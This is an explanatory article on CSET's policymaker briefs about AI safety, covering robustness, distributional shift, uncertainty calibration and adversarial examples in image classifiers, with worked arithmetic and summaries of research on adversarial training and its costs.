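# CSET's "Key Concepts in AI Safety" on robustness and adversarial examples

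## What is the series, and how does it divide up AI safety?

*Key Concepts in AI Safety* is a series of five short briefs that introduce policymakers to AI safety, the branch of machine learning research that looks for the causes of unintended behaviour in AI systems and develops tools to prevent it. Tim G. J. Rudner and Helen Toner wrote the briefs, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, published them between 2021 and 2024. When the series began, Rudner was a doctoral student in computer science at Oxford and a non-resident fellow at CSET, and Toner was CSET's director of strategy. CSET now lists Rudner as an assistant professor of statistical sciences at the University of Toronto.

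The series began in early 2021 with an overview, followed by a brief on robustness and adversarial examples (inputs deliberately constructed to make a model err). Rudner and Toner's *Key Concepts in AI Safety: Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2021) appeared in March 2021 and covers how people can understand a model's decisions. Their *Key Concepts in AI Safety: Specification in Machine Learning* (2021) followed in December and covers the difficulty of telling a system exactly what its designers want. The last paper, Rudner and Toner's *Key Concepts in AI Safety: Reliable Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning* (2024), appeared in June 2024 and covers systems that can signal when they are likely to be wrong. More than two years earlier, in January 2022, Toner had said in an interview that a paper on the subject "for a non-technical audience" was under way (Corr, *The Risks of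 AI*, 2022).

That phrase fits the other briefs too. Rudner and Toner name "a policy audience" in the specification brief and tell readers of the uncertainty brief that they may skip the more technical pages.

### The machine learning behind the briefs

In machine learning, a computer picks up patterns from data instead of following rules that a person wrote. In CSET's robustness brief, Rudner and Toner split a typical method into two parts, a model and a learning algorithm. The model is a statistical description of how inputs relate to outputs. The learning algorithm updates the model as more data comes in, and this process is called training.

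What changes during training is a set of numbers, the parameters. Rudner and Toner explain them with a model that predicts a person's salary from age and years of schooling. In a linear model, which is about as simple as models get, the prediction could be

predicted salary = *a* × age + *b* × years of schooling

where *a* and *b* are the parameters. Take some invented figures. With *a* at $1,000 and *b* at $2,000, the model gives a 40-year-old with 16 years of schooling a salary of $72,000. If that person really earns $80,000, the model is $8,000 out, and the learning algorithm shifts *a* and *b* to shrink errors like this one across everybody in the data. The objective function is the formula that measures how badly the model is doing, so training amounts to pushing its value down. For a model with two parameters a computer can finish the job in under a second.

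A deep neural network can have millions or billions of parameters, which combine with the inputs and with one another in complicated ways. No single parameter corresponds to a recognisable quantity such as age. This complexity lets deep networks capture patterns intricate enough for recognising images or playing Go, but it also means that nobody can tell what the network is doing by looking at its parameters, as anyone can with *a* and *b*.

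A model is of little use if it handles only the examples in its training data. Developers train many image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of millions of images, but want to use them on other pictures. Deep neural networks handle new inputs better than many other approaches. CSET's robustness brief gives the example of a network trained to tell cats from dogs in black-and-white pictures, which will probably cope with colour ones. But it cannot correctly classify a fish if no fish appeared in training. Even the toy salary model has this weakness. It predicts an income of $5,000 a year for a five-year-old with no schooling, because it applies a pattern that does not hold for children. Anyone can foresee that error, but Rudner and Toner warn that people cannot always guess which inputs will differ from the training data in ways that affect a deep network's output.

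### The argument of the overview

Rudner and Toner begin the overview's introduction on CSET's site by comparing machine learning with older engineering. Control theory, the mathematics of keeping a physical system on course by measuring and correcting it, has helped engineers build aircraft and cars that they can validate and guarantee to have an extremely low chance of failure. Nobody yet has a way to give a similar guarantee for a modern machine learning system. Rudner and Toner therefore argue that many of these systems cannot be used without some risk of failing in a situation that nobody foresaw. Such failures can do more harm as machine learning spreads into work where safety and security are critical, so they make the case for a field of research that finds the causes of unintended behaviour and makes it less likely.

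*AI Accidents*, a CSET policy brief (Arnold and Toner, July 2021), explains more fully why the guarantee is missing. Engineers validate many older automated systems by testing them exhaustively or analysing them mathematically. A modern AI system may perform millions or billions of calculations for every action, which leaves far too many possibilities to test. Companies therefore check a sample of the system's decisions by hand. A sample can show that the system behaves acceptably on average, but it gives no confidence about the extreme cases that the overview covers.

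The overview's argument depends on the claim that nobody can put a trustworthy upper limit on a system's chance of failure in conditions outside the tests. This is weaker than claiming that the failure rate is high, since a system without a guarantee might run for years without trouble. The contrast with aircraft is a little too simple. Arnold and Toner bring up the Boeing 737 MAX, which does not use machine learning and which Boeing developed and tested under extreme time pressure. Two of the aircraft crashed, killing hundreds of people. Engineering guarantees are only as good as the assumptions and checking behind them. Still, aviation has an established way of producing such guarantees, which machine learning lacked.

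Three years later, in the uncertainty brief, Rudner and Toner repeat that no mathematical guarantee ensures that a model will perform as well in deployment as it did in the laboratory. Some researchers want to provide such guarantees. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) sets out a family of approaches with three components: a mathematical description of how the system affects the outside world, a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the system against both. This would bring AI closer to the standard that the overview borrows from control theory. But such a proof applies only to the world as described, and the description may leave out situations that nobody foresaw.

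The overview is narrower than its title may suggest, because Rudner and Toner confine "AI safety" to technical solutions. They set aside how to integrate AI systems into existing networks and how to train operators to work with them, though they grant that both deserve substantial attention. That limit is reasonable for a short primer, but it excludes a good deal of what causes accidents. Arnold and Toner's list of factors that make AI accidents more likely includes untrained or distracted users and competitive pressure to deploy a system before it is ready. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) objects to drawing such lines at all, arguing that people should judge every effort to prevent or reduce harm from AI on its merits, without arbitrary distinctions.

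### Robustness, assurance and specification

CSET's overview sorts technical AI safety problems into three categories and defines each briefly. The examples below come from Arnold and Toner, who use the same categories and illustrate them with invented accidents, most of them based on real incidents.

**Robustness** means that a system keeps operating within safe limits even in unfamiliar settings. In one of the scenarios, a company trains its driverless taxis to brake when they detect a human face close to the windscreen. Engineers test this on the company's range by stepping in front of speeding cars, and the cars stop, but the tests don't include posters. When several cities put advertisements for a Bruce Springsteen tour on their buses, the taxis detect the singer's printed face, brake hard whenever a bus is near, and cause thousands of collisions.

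**Assurance** seeks to establish that human operators can easily analyse and understand a system. In the example scenario, a program directs New York's ambulances to hospitals with free beds. It works very well through November and December, but on January 1 it starts sending calls from all over the city to a few hospitals in Queens, and patients die waiting. The dispatchers had noticed the odd pattern but had no way to tell whether it was a mistake. The program had made strange choices before that turned out well, so they "just figured the AI knew what it was doing."

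**Specification** is about making the system's behaviour match its designer's intentions. For example, during a wildfire near Los Angeles, an overturned truck blocks a motorway, and navigation apps send drivers down the streets alongside, which are quiet because everyone has fled the fire. The apps find roads with little traffic, exactly as they were designed to, but they were not designed to take fires into account.

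The overview's definition of assurance is the narrowest of several in use, covering only people's understanding of a system. This may explain why the series addresses assurance through a brief on interpretability. Arnold and Toner instead define a failure of assurance as occurring when people cannot adequately monitor or control a system while it runs. People can lose control even of a system they understand perfectly, for instance because it acts in microseconds.

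### Where the division came from

Before Rudner and Toner used the three categories, Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues had set them out in a September 2018 post for the safety team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, titled "Building safe artificial intelligence: specification, robustness, and assurance". The scheme was soon familiar to researchers. *Safe Machine Learning*, a tutorial at the 2019 International Conference on Machine Learning, sorted current safety research under the same three headings and likewise included controlling systems during operation under assurance.

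The categories in CSET's overview almost certainly came from DeepMind's safety team, although the overview's introduction doesn't name a source. In their acknowledgments, Arnold and Toner credit Ortega, Maini and the DeepMind safety team for "the three-part framework", and refer readers to *Key Concepts in AI Safety* for more detail on it. Rudner and Toner also thank Maini, among others, for feedback on the specification brief. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) trace their own, similar breakdown to the DeepMind post and to a list of research topics from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation.

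Other researchers divide the field differently. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini, Schulman and colleagues, 2021) also begins with robustness, but its other categories are monitoring, alignment and systemic safety, according to Hendrycks's 2023 summary. Its robustness category covers extreme and unusual events as well as hostile ones. One example is the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading systems overreacted to odd market movements, set off a feedback loop and wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes. The danger in such a case comes partly from how the systems react to one another, which is easy to miss with a definition that considers one system at a time.

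### How much research there was

Toner and Acharya wanted to know how much work researchers were doing under these headings. They used CSET's Map of Science, which groups papers into clusters based on how they cite one another. For two of the categories they looked for a narrower topic: interpretability, in effect, for assurance, and reward learning for specification. In reward learning, a system infers its goal from people's behaviour or feedback instead of being given a fixed formula.

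They drew up a list of keywords and found 42 clusters in which at least 5 percent of the papers used one of them and at least half of the papers were about AI. Many of these clusters were about other topics, such as spelling correction or electronic health records. After reading the titles of 20 to 30 papers in each cluster, they kept 13. They then read a random sample of titles and abstracts from each of the 13, estimated what share was relevant to safety, and dropped every cluster below 40 percent. Eight clusters remained, with 15,197 papers.

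| Area | Clusters | Papers | Relevant share, by cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | 79–96% |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | 79–86% |
| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 | 62–81% |

The shares have a margin of error of ten percentage points either way. Those for reward learning are the least reliable, since the main text gives 81 percent for one cluster and the appendix gives 56. Toner and Acharya had doubts about the category as a whole, because much of the work in it seemed aimed at making robots more responsive to their users and had little to do with safety.

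They counted over 1.9 million papers in AI-heavy clusters of every kind by the same method, so safety research may have made up less than 1 percent of the total. This estimate is rough because the eight clusters include some papers unrelated to safety and omit relevant papers in other clusters. The growth trend is more reliable. The robustness clusters contain almost nothing from before 2014, grow slowly from about 2015 and grow quickly from around 2017. American papers outnumbered Chinese ones, though both countries' output rose fast between 2018 and 2020. In interpretability, the European Union published almost as many papers as the United States, and China published far fewer.

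Robustness was the most cohesive of the three areas, and adversarial examples dominated it. One cluster, almost exclusively on that topic, holds 4,406 of the 6,154 robustness papers, or about 72 percent. Toner and Acharya wonder whether the topic's prestige has drawn researchers away from related problems. Their search probably caused some of the imbalance. Its keywords included "adversarial example" and "adversarial learning" but not "distributional shift", the term for a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Researchers use that term in so many areas of machine learning that it would not have narrowed the search. A cluster of papers about unfamiliar inputs with no attacker involved could easily have fallen short of the 5 percent threshold for the list.

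## Why do learning systems fail on unfamiliar inputs?

CSET's robustness brief describes a classifier trained on black-and-white pictures of cats and dogs. Colour pictures and pictures of fish are both unfamiliar to it, but in different ways. A cat in colour looks different from the training pictures, but the correct label, "cat", is still one of the model's possible outputs. There is no correct output for a fish, because the model can only answer "cat" or "dog". A better model might handle more unusual pictures of cats, but it couldn't identify a fish with only those two outputs.

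Both cases are examples of distributional shift. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) describes the milder one, covariate shift, in terms of probability. If X is the input and Y is the correct answer, then P(X), the mix of inputs, changes, while P(Y|X), the chance of each answer given a particular input, stays the same. Researchers commonly call a change in the answers themselves a "semantic shift", and the fish is an example.

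Shift causes trouble because of what training rewards. The objective function counts errors on the training data and nothing else, so a network can do well by relying on any pattern that happens to hold there. Suppose that every polar bear in the training pictures stands on snow. Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, describe a way to check for a shortcut: cover up the bear and see whether the model still places the animal in the Arctic, going by the snow alone. Such a shortcut does no damage until somebody photographs a bear in a zoo. The result is brittleness, meaning good performance on familiar inputs combined with abrupt failure on others. (A system can also stay competent in a new setting but pursue the wrong goal there, which researchers call goal misgeneralization.)

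### Snow and fish in numbers

Rudner and Toner illustrate distributional shift with a self-driving car that learned from San Francisco's roads and then has to drive through a Boston winter. Some invented figures show what can happen. Say that a model is 95 percent accurate in clear weather and 60 percent accurate in snow, and that snow makes up 2 percent of cases at first and 40 percent after a move:

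before: 0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 60% = 94.3%

after: 0.60 × 95% + 0.40 × 60% = 81%

The model is the same in both lines. It was always weak in snow, but snow was so rare in the first city that this barely affected the average. If the first city had no snow, the engineers would not have the 60 percent figure. Rudner and Toner consider a shift like this fairly easy to manage when engineers can foresee the weather and prepare for it. They worry more about shifts that nobody anticipates.

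The fish leads to a different problem. A classifier typically computes a raw score for each class, then converts the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax, which raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total. Suppose, again as an illustration, that a picture of a fish gets a score of 4 for "cat" and 1 for "dog":

P(cat) = e⁴ / (e⁴ + e¹) = 54.6 / (54.6 + 2.7) ≈ 95%

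So the model classifies the fish as a cat with 95 percent confidence. This confidence depends only on the gap between the two scores. Scores of −6 and −9 would also give 95 percent, even though they might mean that the picture looks like neither animal. The probabilities have to add up to one, so they can show that one class fits better than the other but not that both fit badly.

Rudner and Toner explain that adding a "none of the above" class doesn't solve the problem, because the model would have to learn that class from examples, and developers don't have data covering everything that could fall into it. For example, a system that reads handwritten postcodes might have to process a squashed bug.

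### Does robustness to one change carry over to another?

Researchers usually test how models handle distribution shift by altering images, because blur and artificial fog are easy to apply and measure. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues ran 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions to see whether models that withstand these synthetic changes also withstand natural ones. The natural tests used unmodified images, including those in ImageNetV2, a new test set built to replicate ImageNet's original one. People do about as well on both sets.

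They first had to separate robustness from plain accuracy. In their example, one model falls from 80 percent on the standard test to 75 on the shifted one, and another from 90 to 76. The second is still slightly ahead on the shifted test, but it has lost far more. Taori and colleagues therefore measured what they call effective robustness:

ρ = accuracy on the shifted test − accuracy expected from the standard test

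The expected figure comes from a curve fitted to ordinary models. A model that does only as well as its standard accuracy predicts has a ρ of zero.

Most robustness techniques left ρ close to zero on the natural tests, even when they worked well on synthetic ones. The correlation between robustness to image corruptions and robustness to ImageNetV2 was only 0.24. But models made robust to adversarial examples gave steadier answers from one video frame to the next, though they were usually less accurate. Training on larger and more varied datasets also helped slightly with several kinds of natural shift. In the best case on ImageNetV2, training on 300 million pictures reduced the loss of accuracy from 8.6 percentage points to 7.5.

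### How newer models cope

Those results describe the models of 2020, and the old tests are now much less informative. Developers now train vision models on huge collections of web pictures, many of which are already blurred, noisy or damaged by compression. A good score on a blurred picture may therefore show only that the model has seen blur in training. Li and colleagues designed six distortions that are rare even on the web, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with stickers, and tested 58 vision models on them.

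One large model correctly sorted 99.8 percent of the undistorted pictures into 16 categories, but only 24.6 percent of those with stickers, averaged over five levels of difficulty. People also found the distortions hard. The best model clearly beat the best of 19 laboratory volunteers on three of the six distortions and roughly matched that person on the other three. The volunteers had only two and a half seconds to view each picture, which probably helped the models. Still, people had easily outperformed models in similar experiments a few years earlier, so this is real progress on inputs that the models had probably never encountered.

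Li and colleagues then trained the large model further on distorted pictures. Its accuracy rose to 67.4 percent with stickers and stayed above 99 percent on clean pictures. This fits Rudner and Toner's view that engineers can deal with a shift once they know about it.

Later evidence supports the robustness brief's warning that people cannot always guess which inputs will cause trouble. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, under 133 image changes. On the more visual of their two sets of questions, drastically darkening the picture lowered scores by an average of 1.6 percentage points, while a mild distortion resembling frosted glass lowered them by 8.1. Most of the mild changes did almost no harm, but every model lost at least 26 points under its worst change, and the largest losses came from resampling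 or warping the picture. All the models were open and modest in size, so the figures may not apply to the strongest systems.

Designing a model for robustness still doesn't reliably improve its performance on natural images. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026), a version of the image model CLIP designed for robustness scored only 34 percent on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that an earlier network had misclassified. SigLIP2, a newer model not designed specifically for robustness, performed better in nearly every test.

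AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools, can fail when instructions are phrased in an unfamiliar way. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on general research tasks and simulated customer service. They made tools fail at random, changed data formats and reworded instructions without altering the meaning. Most models handled the tool failures and format changes well, but many struggled with reworded instructions, although the latest models generally did somewhat better. An agent might therefore cope with a broken tool but fail when a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

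Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. It is easy to read too much into this conclusion, because they designed their measures so that higher accuracy would not automatically count as higher reliability. An agent that fails less often is more useful even if it is no more reliable by these measures. In *New Paper*, an AI as Normal Technology post about the study, they concede that reliability might stop mattering if accuracy gets high enough.

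### Can a system signal that it is out of its depth?

If nobody can prepare a model for every input, the next best option is a model that warns users when it is likely to be wrong. The car could sound an alarm in the snow and hand control to the driver. The 2024 uncertainty brief covers such warnings, which depend on calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Rudner and Toner give the example of a model that looks for disease in retinal scans. If the model is calibrated, eight in ten of the scans to which it gives an 80 percent chance of disease do show disease. A doctor can use these figures because a patient with a 30 percent chance needs different follow-up from one with a 0.1 percent chance, even though the model would class both as probably healthy.

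Softmax probabilities are not a reliable measure of a model's uncertainty. Training pushes a model towards correct answers and penalises confident mistakes to some extent, but only on the training data. Predictions with a score of 99.9 percent are not necessarily right more often than those with a score of 95 percent. Rudner and Toner describe four ways to estimate uncertainty better.

In deterministic methods, developers train a single model on one dataset, then train it to be highly uncertain about examples from a second. This works well for inputs like those in the second dataset. But the developers have to choose that dataset, so they face the "none of the above" problem again. A retina model that has learned to flag blurred scans may still fail without warning on scans from another hospital's equipment.

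Ensembles use several models instead of one. Developers train each model from a different random starting point, sometimes on different parts of the data, then average the predictions and use their spread as the measure of uncertainty. The predictions tend to agree on familiar inputs, where the training data strongly constrains the answer, and to differ elsewhere. Ensembles often give good uncertainty estimates in practice, but training several models takes a lot of computation. The models can also all make the same mistake. If they all classify the fish as a cat, the spread is small and the estimated uncertainty is low. Rudner and Toner advise against relying on ensembles where users must be able to trust the system to detect when it is likely to fail.

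Conformal prediction gives a range instead of a single answer and guarantees how often such ranges will contain the true value. In a simple version, a weather forecaster sets aside some past days, checks how far the model's temperature forecasts were off, and finds the margin that would have covered 95 percent of the errors. Adding that margin above and below each new forecast gives ranges that should contain the true temperature about 95 times in 100. This guarantee assumes that the new days come from the same process as the old ones. It can therefore fail under distributional shift, which is when a warning is needed, and often nobody can tell that the assumption has failed.

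Bayesian inference treats each parameter as uncertain. In the salary model, the value of a year of schooling would be a range of possible amounts, each with a probability, instead of exactly $2,000. The predicted salary would then also be a range with probabilities. Exact Bayesian inference represents the model's uncertainty accurately, but it is infeasible for modern neural networks, so researchers use approximations that don't guarantee this accuracy.

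Rudner and Toner still recommend such methods as an extra layer of safety, since research shows that they improve uncertainty estimates in most settings. But they warn that a confidence figure can give users a false sense of security if they forget that the model can be wrong even when its confidence is high.

Users can also ask a language model how confident it is. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models this way on 200 multiple-choice questions, some of which could be answered only by someone who had been at a particular place on a particular day. It used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and states 25 percent confidence scores 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse. The two best scored 0.103,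 slightly better than a human tester's 0.105.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. That particular comparison is weak, because the two models in question have the same score to three decimal places. The human tester makes the point better, with a nearly identical Brier score but only 70.5 percent of answers right, against 82.7 percent for the most accurate model.

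Even a well-calibrated model may not give a useful warning of its errors. If a model is right on 80 percent of its tasks and states 80 percent confidence on every one, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which 20 percent it got wrong. Rabanser and colleagues separately measured discrimination, which is how well a model's confidence distinguishes its successes from its failures. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on customer service tasks but not on general research tasks, and it got worse in some of the newest models.

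### Why a better test score may not mean a more reliable system

Calibration and discrimination are not the only properties that can come apart. An article that CSET published on reliability metrics, summarising research that it funded at Stanford University, covers five. For a model that finds tumours in medical images, they are:

- accuracy on images from the scanner used in training
- accuracy on images from other scanners
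- the ability to flag a type of tumour that was not in the training data
- calibration
- resistance to images that somebody has tampered with

The Stanford team evaluated more than 500 models on three tasks: recognising animal species, classifying cancer in medical images and identifying land use from satellite pictures. Almost every change to training improved only one of the five properties. For example, adding slightly edited copies of the training pictures helped with moderately changed inputs but did not clearly improve calibration or the detection of inputs that were entirely out of scope. In the technical paper behind the article, Corso and colleagues suggest that this happens because modern networks have so many parameters that fixing one aspect of their behaviour leaves the others largely unconstrained.

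When these properties are independent, developers may be able to combine several fixes without one undoing another. But improving the measured properties may do nothing for unmeasured ones, including performance in the real world. The properties are sometimes related, though. Taori and colleagues could predict an ordinary model's accuracy on the shifted data in ImageNetV2 almost perfectly from its standard accuracy.

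Pre-training was the main exception. Models first trained on a broad collection of data and then trained further for the task did better across the reliability measures, though they were slightly less accurate on familiar inputs. Their combined reliability score was over 10 percent higher than that of models trained from scratch.

That combined score is the plain average of the five properties, so it can hide a failure on one of them. A model with 0.9 on four properties and zero on the fifth gets a higher score (0.72) than a model with 0.7 on all five. Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of their own overall score for this reason. CSET's article likewise advises policymakers to decide which properties matter for each use rather than rely on a single technical test for reliability. Resistance to tampering, for example, may matter little for a hospital's tumour classifier but a great deal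 for a system that moderates online content.

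## How do adversarial examples work, and can they be prevented?

A model can meet inputs that make it fail by chance, but an attacker can also search for them. In CSET's robustness brief, Rudner and Toner call adversarial examples "a particularly challenging type of input" and introduce them along with an approach to preventing the failures they cause. They warn that people cannot always guess which inputs will cause trouble. This matters most for adversarial examples, because an adversarial picture can look identical to one that the model classifies correctly. In the best-known case, researchers changed every pixel in a photograph of a panda by less than one brightness level of an ordinary image file, and a network that had recognised the panda labelled it a gibbon.

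### How small changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the best-known explanation of how this can happen. It starts with a linear model. For example, such a model could classify a grey picture of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, by multiplying each brightness by a weight and adding up the results. A positive score means "cat" and a negative one means "dog". Suppose every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.01, which is about two and a half of the 256 levels in an ordinary image file.

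To raise the score, the attacker brightens every pixel with a positive weight and darkens every pixel with a negative one. Each change moves the score by only 0.0001, but they all push the same way:

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.0

If the changes are random, about half of them push the score up and half push it down, so they mostly cancel. The typical movement grows with the square root of the number of pixels:

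√10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01

The attack is therefore 100 times as strong as random noise, although it changes each pixel by the same amount. In general, the attacker can move the score by ε × m × n, where ε is the largest change allowed per pixel, m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of pixels. A larger picture lets the attacker move the score further without making the change to each pixel easier to see. Because random noise is so much weaker, a developer could test a model on thousands of noisy pictures and never find the problem.

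In a deep network, the effect of changing a pixel depends on the rest of the image, but a computer can calculate a gradient that shows whether brightening that pixel slightly would raise or lower the network's error. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the network's parameters. Goodfellow and colleagues' "fast gradient sign method" changes every pixel by a fixed amount, ε, in whichever direction raises the error. They tested it on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with changes of up to a quarter of the brightness range, which leave the digits readable. A type of network that normally gets about 1 percent of the digits wrong misclassified 89.4 percent of them, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent, so a warning based on the network's confidence would not have helped.

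The arithmetic is exact only for linear models. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that deep networks are vulnerable because they also behave almost linearly around any given input. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that networks are less linear in the adversarial direction than in a random one, so linearity can't be the full explanation. The fast method still works on deep networks, presumably because the attacker needs only a rough idea of which way to push each pixel.

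Attackers don't always need access to the model, because an adversarial example made for one network often fools another that has a different design or was trained on different data.

### Training on the attacks

An obvious remedy is adversarial training, in which developers add adversarial examples to the training data with their correct labels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a single min-max problem:

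min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x for a picture, y for its correct label and L for the size of the error. The attacker's change to the picture is δ, which must stay within a fixed limit, such as 0.01 per pixel.

The part in brackets is the attack, in which the computer holds the parameters fixed and looks for the change to a picture that makes the error as large as possible. Mądry and colleagues did this by taking a small fast gradient step, pulling back any pixel that had gone past the limit, and repeating. The outer part is the defence, in which the learning algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on the altered pictures. The computer then has to search for new attacks, because the old ones may no longer be the worst for the changed model.

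If the error stays small even under the worst allowed change, no allowed change can fool the model on those pictures. The search finds a bad change but doesn't guarantee that it is the worst. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search 100,000 times on individual pictures and kept getting nearly the same error. They reasonably conjectured, but did not prove, that no attack relying on gradients would do much better.

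The linear model shows what adversarial training changes. Suppose that in a typical cat picture, 100 of the pixels lean towards "cat" by 0.2 each, and the other 9,900 lean the same way by only 0.005. The score is

100 × 0.01 × 0.2 + 9,900 × 0.01 × 0.005 ≈ 0.7

which is correctly positive. The attacker can take away 1.0, which makes it −0.3, or "dog". The faint pixels are to blame, since the attacker can push each of them twice as far as it leans. In the worst case they count against the right answer, so adversarial training drives their weights towards zero. With only the 100 strong pixels left, the score is 0.2 and the attacker can move it by just 0.01. The model now resists the attack, but it no longer uses the evidence in 9,900 pixels, which might have settled a difficult case.

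Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarial training cut the error rate on adversarial images of digits from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. Photographs are harder to defend. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, Mądry and colleagues' network classified 46 percent correctly under the strongest attacks they tried. They concluded that secure neural networks were "within reach". Nine years later, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, reported that an adversarially trained network classified 61.6 percent correctly when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 levels. They trained it for an experiment rather than to set a record, so better networks may exist. Still, a standard network classifies about 95 percent of the unaltered pictures correctly.

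### What robustness costs

In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) measured the drawbacks of adversarial training on a small robot that follows a person at a distance of about a metre. One network recognises hand gestures that switch this behaviour on and off, and another turns laser scanner readings into steering commands.

The researchers first trained the gesture network to withstand changes of up to two brightness levels per pixel, which people cannot see. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 98.4 to 71.9 percent. Across seven test scenarios, it wrongly switched the robot's mode 18 times, compared with twice for a network with standard training. When they trained the network to withstand changes of only one level, accuracy fell to 92.8 percent and it made two wrong switches, the same number as with standard training.

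Lechner and colleagues generalised adversarial training for a robot's steering network so that they could prove the robot would not drive forward when its scanner detected something right in front of it. The network with standard training completed all seven scenarios, but an attacker could make it drive the robot forward when a large object was ten centimetres away. Three versions with increasingly strict safety requirements completed five, four and none of the scenarios. The robot that was immune to the attack couldn't get down a narrow hallway.

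Seven scenarios with one robot are limited evidence, but *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022) tested newer training methods on three tasks, including autonomous driving, and reached a similar conclusion. The methods helped somewhat, but the loss of ordinary accuracy still outweighed the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude.

That tradeoff is not worthwhile for a robot that nobody is likely to attack. In *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense*, a CSET brief on the same tradeoff, Hoffman (2021) considers computer network defense, where attacks are routine. Machine learning used there has to work reliably under sustained attack without constant human supervision, and a high score on harmless inputs is weak evidence that it can.

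Making a model more robust does not always make it less accurate. Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarial training slightly reduced the error rate on ordinary digits, from 0.94 percent to 0.84 percent. How much accuracy a model loses probably depends on how much of the useful evidence is faint, like the 9,900 pixels in the example.

### Bugs or features?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that real pictures contain many "non-robust" features, which are measurable properties that help predict the correct label but that a small change to the picture can reverse. Training a network to predict labels doesn't favor an animal's ears and tail over a pattern too faint for people to see if both predict the label. An attacker can therefore change the network's answer by altering the pattern, without changing the ears or tail.

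They tested this by building a dataset with wrong labels. For example, they slightly altered a picture of a dog until a standard network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". They did this to the whole CIFAR-10 training set, so the pictures looked almost the same as before but nearly all the labels appeared wrong. Then they trained a new network on this data and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures.

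If the alterations were meaningless noise, the new network should have learned nothing useful, but it got 63.3 percent right, compared with 10 percent for guessing. In a harder version, the wrong labels followed a fixed rule, so that every dog might be labeled a cat. A network that learned from what people can see would then label dogs as cats in the test and be wrong nearly every time. The new network still got 43.7 percent right. It must have learned something about real cats from the alterations, because the pictures contained nothing else to learn it from. The result also helps explain why attacks carry over from one network to another, because networks trained on similar data tend to pick up the same faint patterns.

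Ilyas and colleagues did not claim that every adversarial example works this way, and Crawford and colleagues found a second kind. Crawford's team trained four extra copies of a network from different random starting points and checked whether attacks on the original also affected the copies. An attack that did had probably altered a feature that all the networks had learned, while one that didn't had exploited a flaw specific to the original network, which they call an adversarial bug. When they designed attacks that did not affect the copies, ordinary adjustments such as cropping or rotating the picture restored the correct label about 86 percent of the time. Attacks made in the usual way still worked after the same adjustments about 95 percent of the time.

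Weak attacks often relied on bugs, while stronger ones mostly altered features. Adversarial training protected well against bugs but failed once the attacker could change pixels enough to alter the predictive features. Developers may therefore be able to remove many bugs without much loss, but a network that ignores a useful feature loses the benefit of that feature.

The features account makes adversarial examples seem much less mysterious by treating them as an extreme case of distributional shift, in which an attacker picks the worst possible shift. The network uses the faint pattern as a shortcut, just as it might use snow to recognise a polar bear. On this view, protection against tiny pixel changes is only a small part of robustness, and it can weaken other parts. For example, adversarial training can make a network worse at recognising things in fog.

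### Can adversarial examples fool people?

If the faint patterns carry real information, people might respond to them too. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) blurred the input to ten networks to imitate the human eye, then designed alterations to fool all ten at once. They showed the pictures to 38 people for about 70 milliseconds each and asked, for instance, whether the animal was a cat or a dog. The changes were noticeable, but would not make a cat look like a dog to somebody with time to look properly.

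People made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on clean ones. They also made more mistakes than when Elsayed and colleagues added the same alteration upside down, so a general loss of picture quality does not explain the result. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong answers. When shown an aeroplane altered to suggest a dog, they chose "dog" over "cat" more often than chance.

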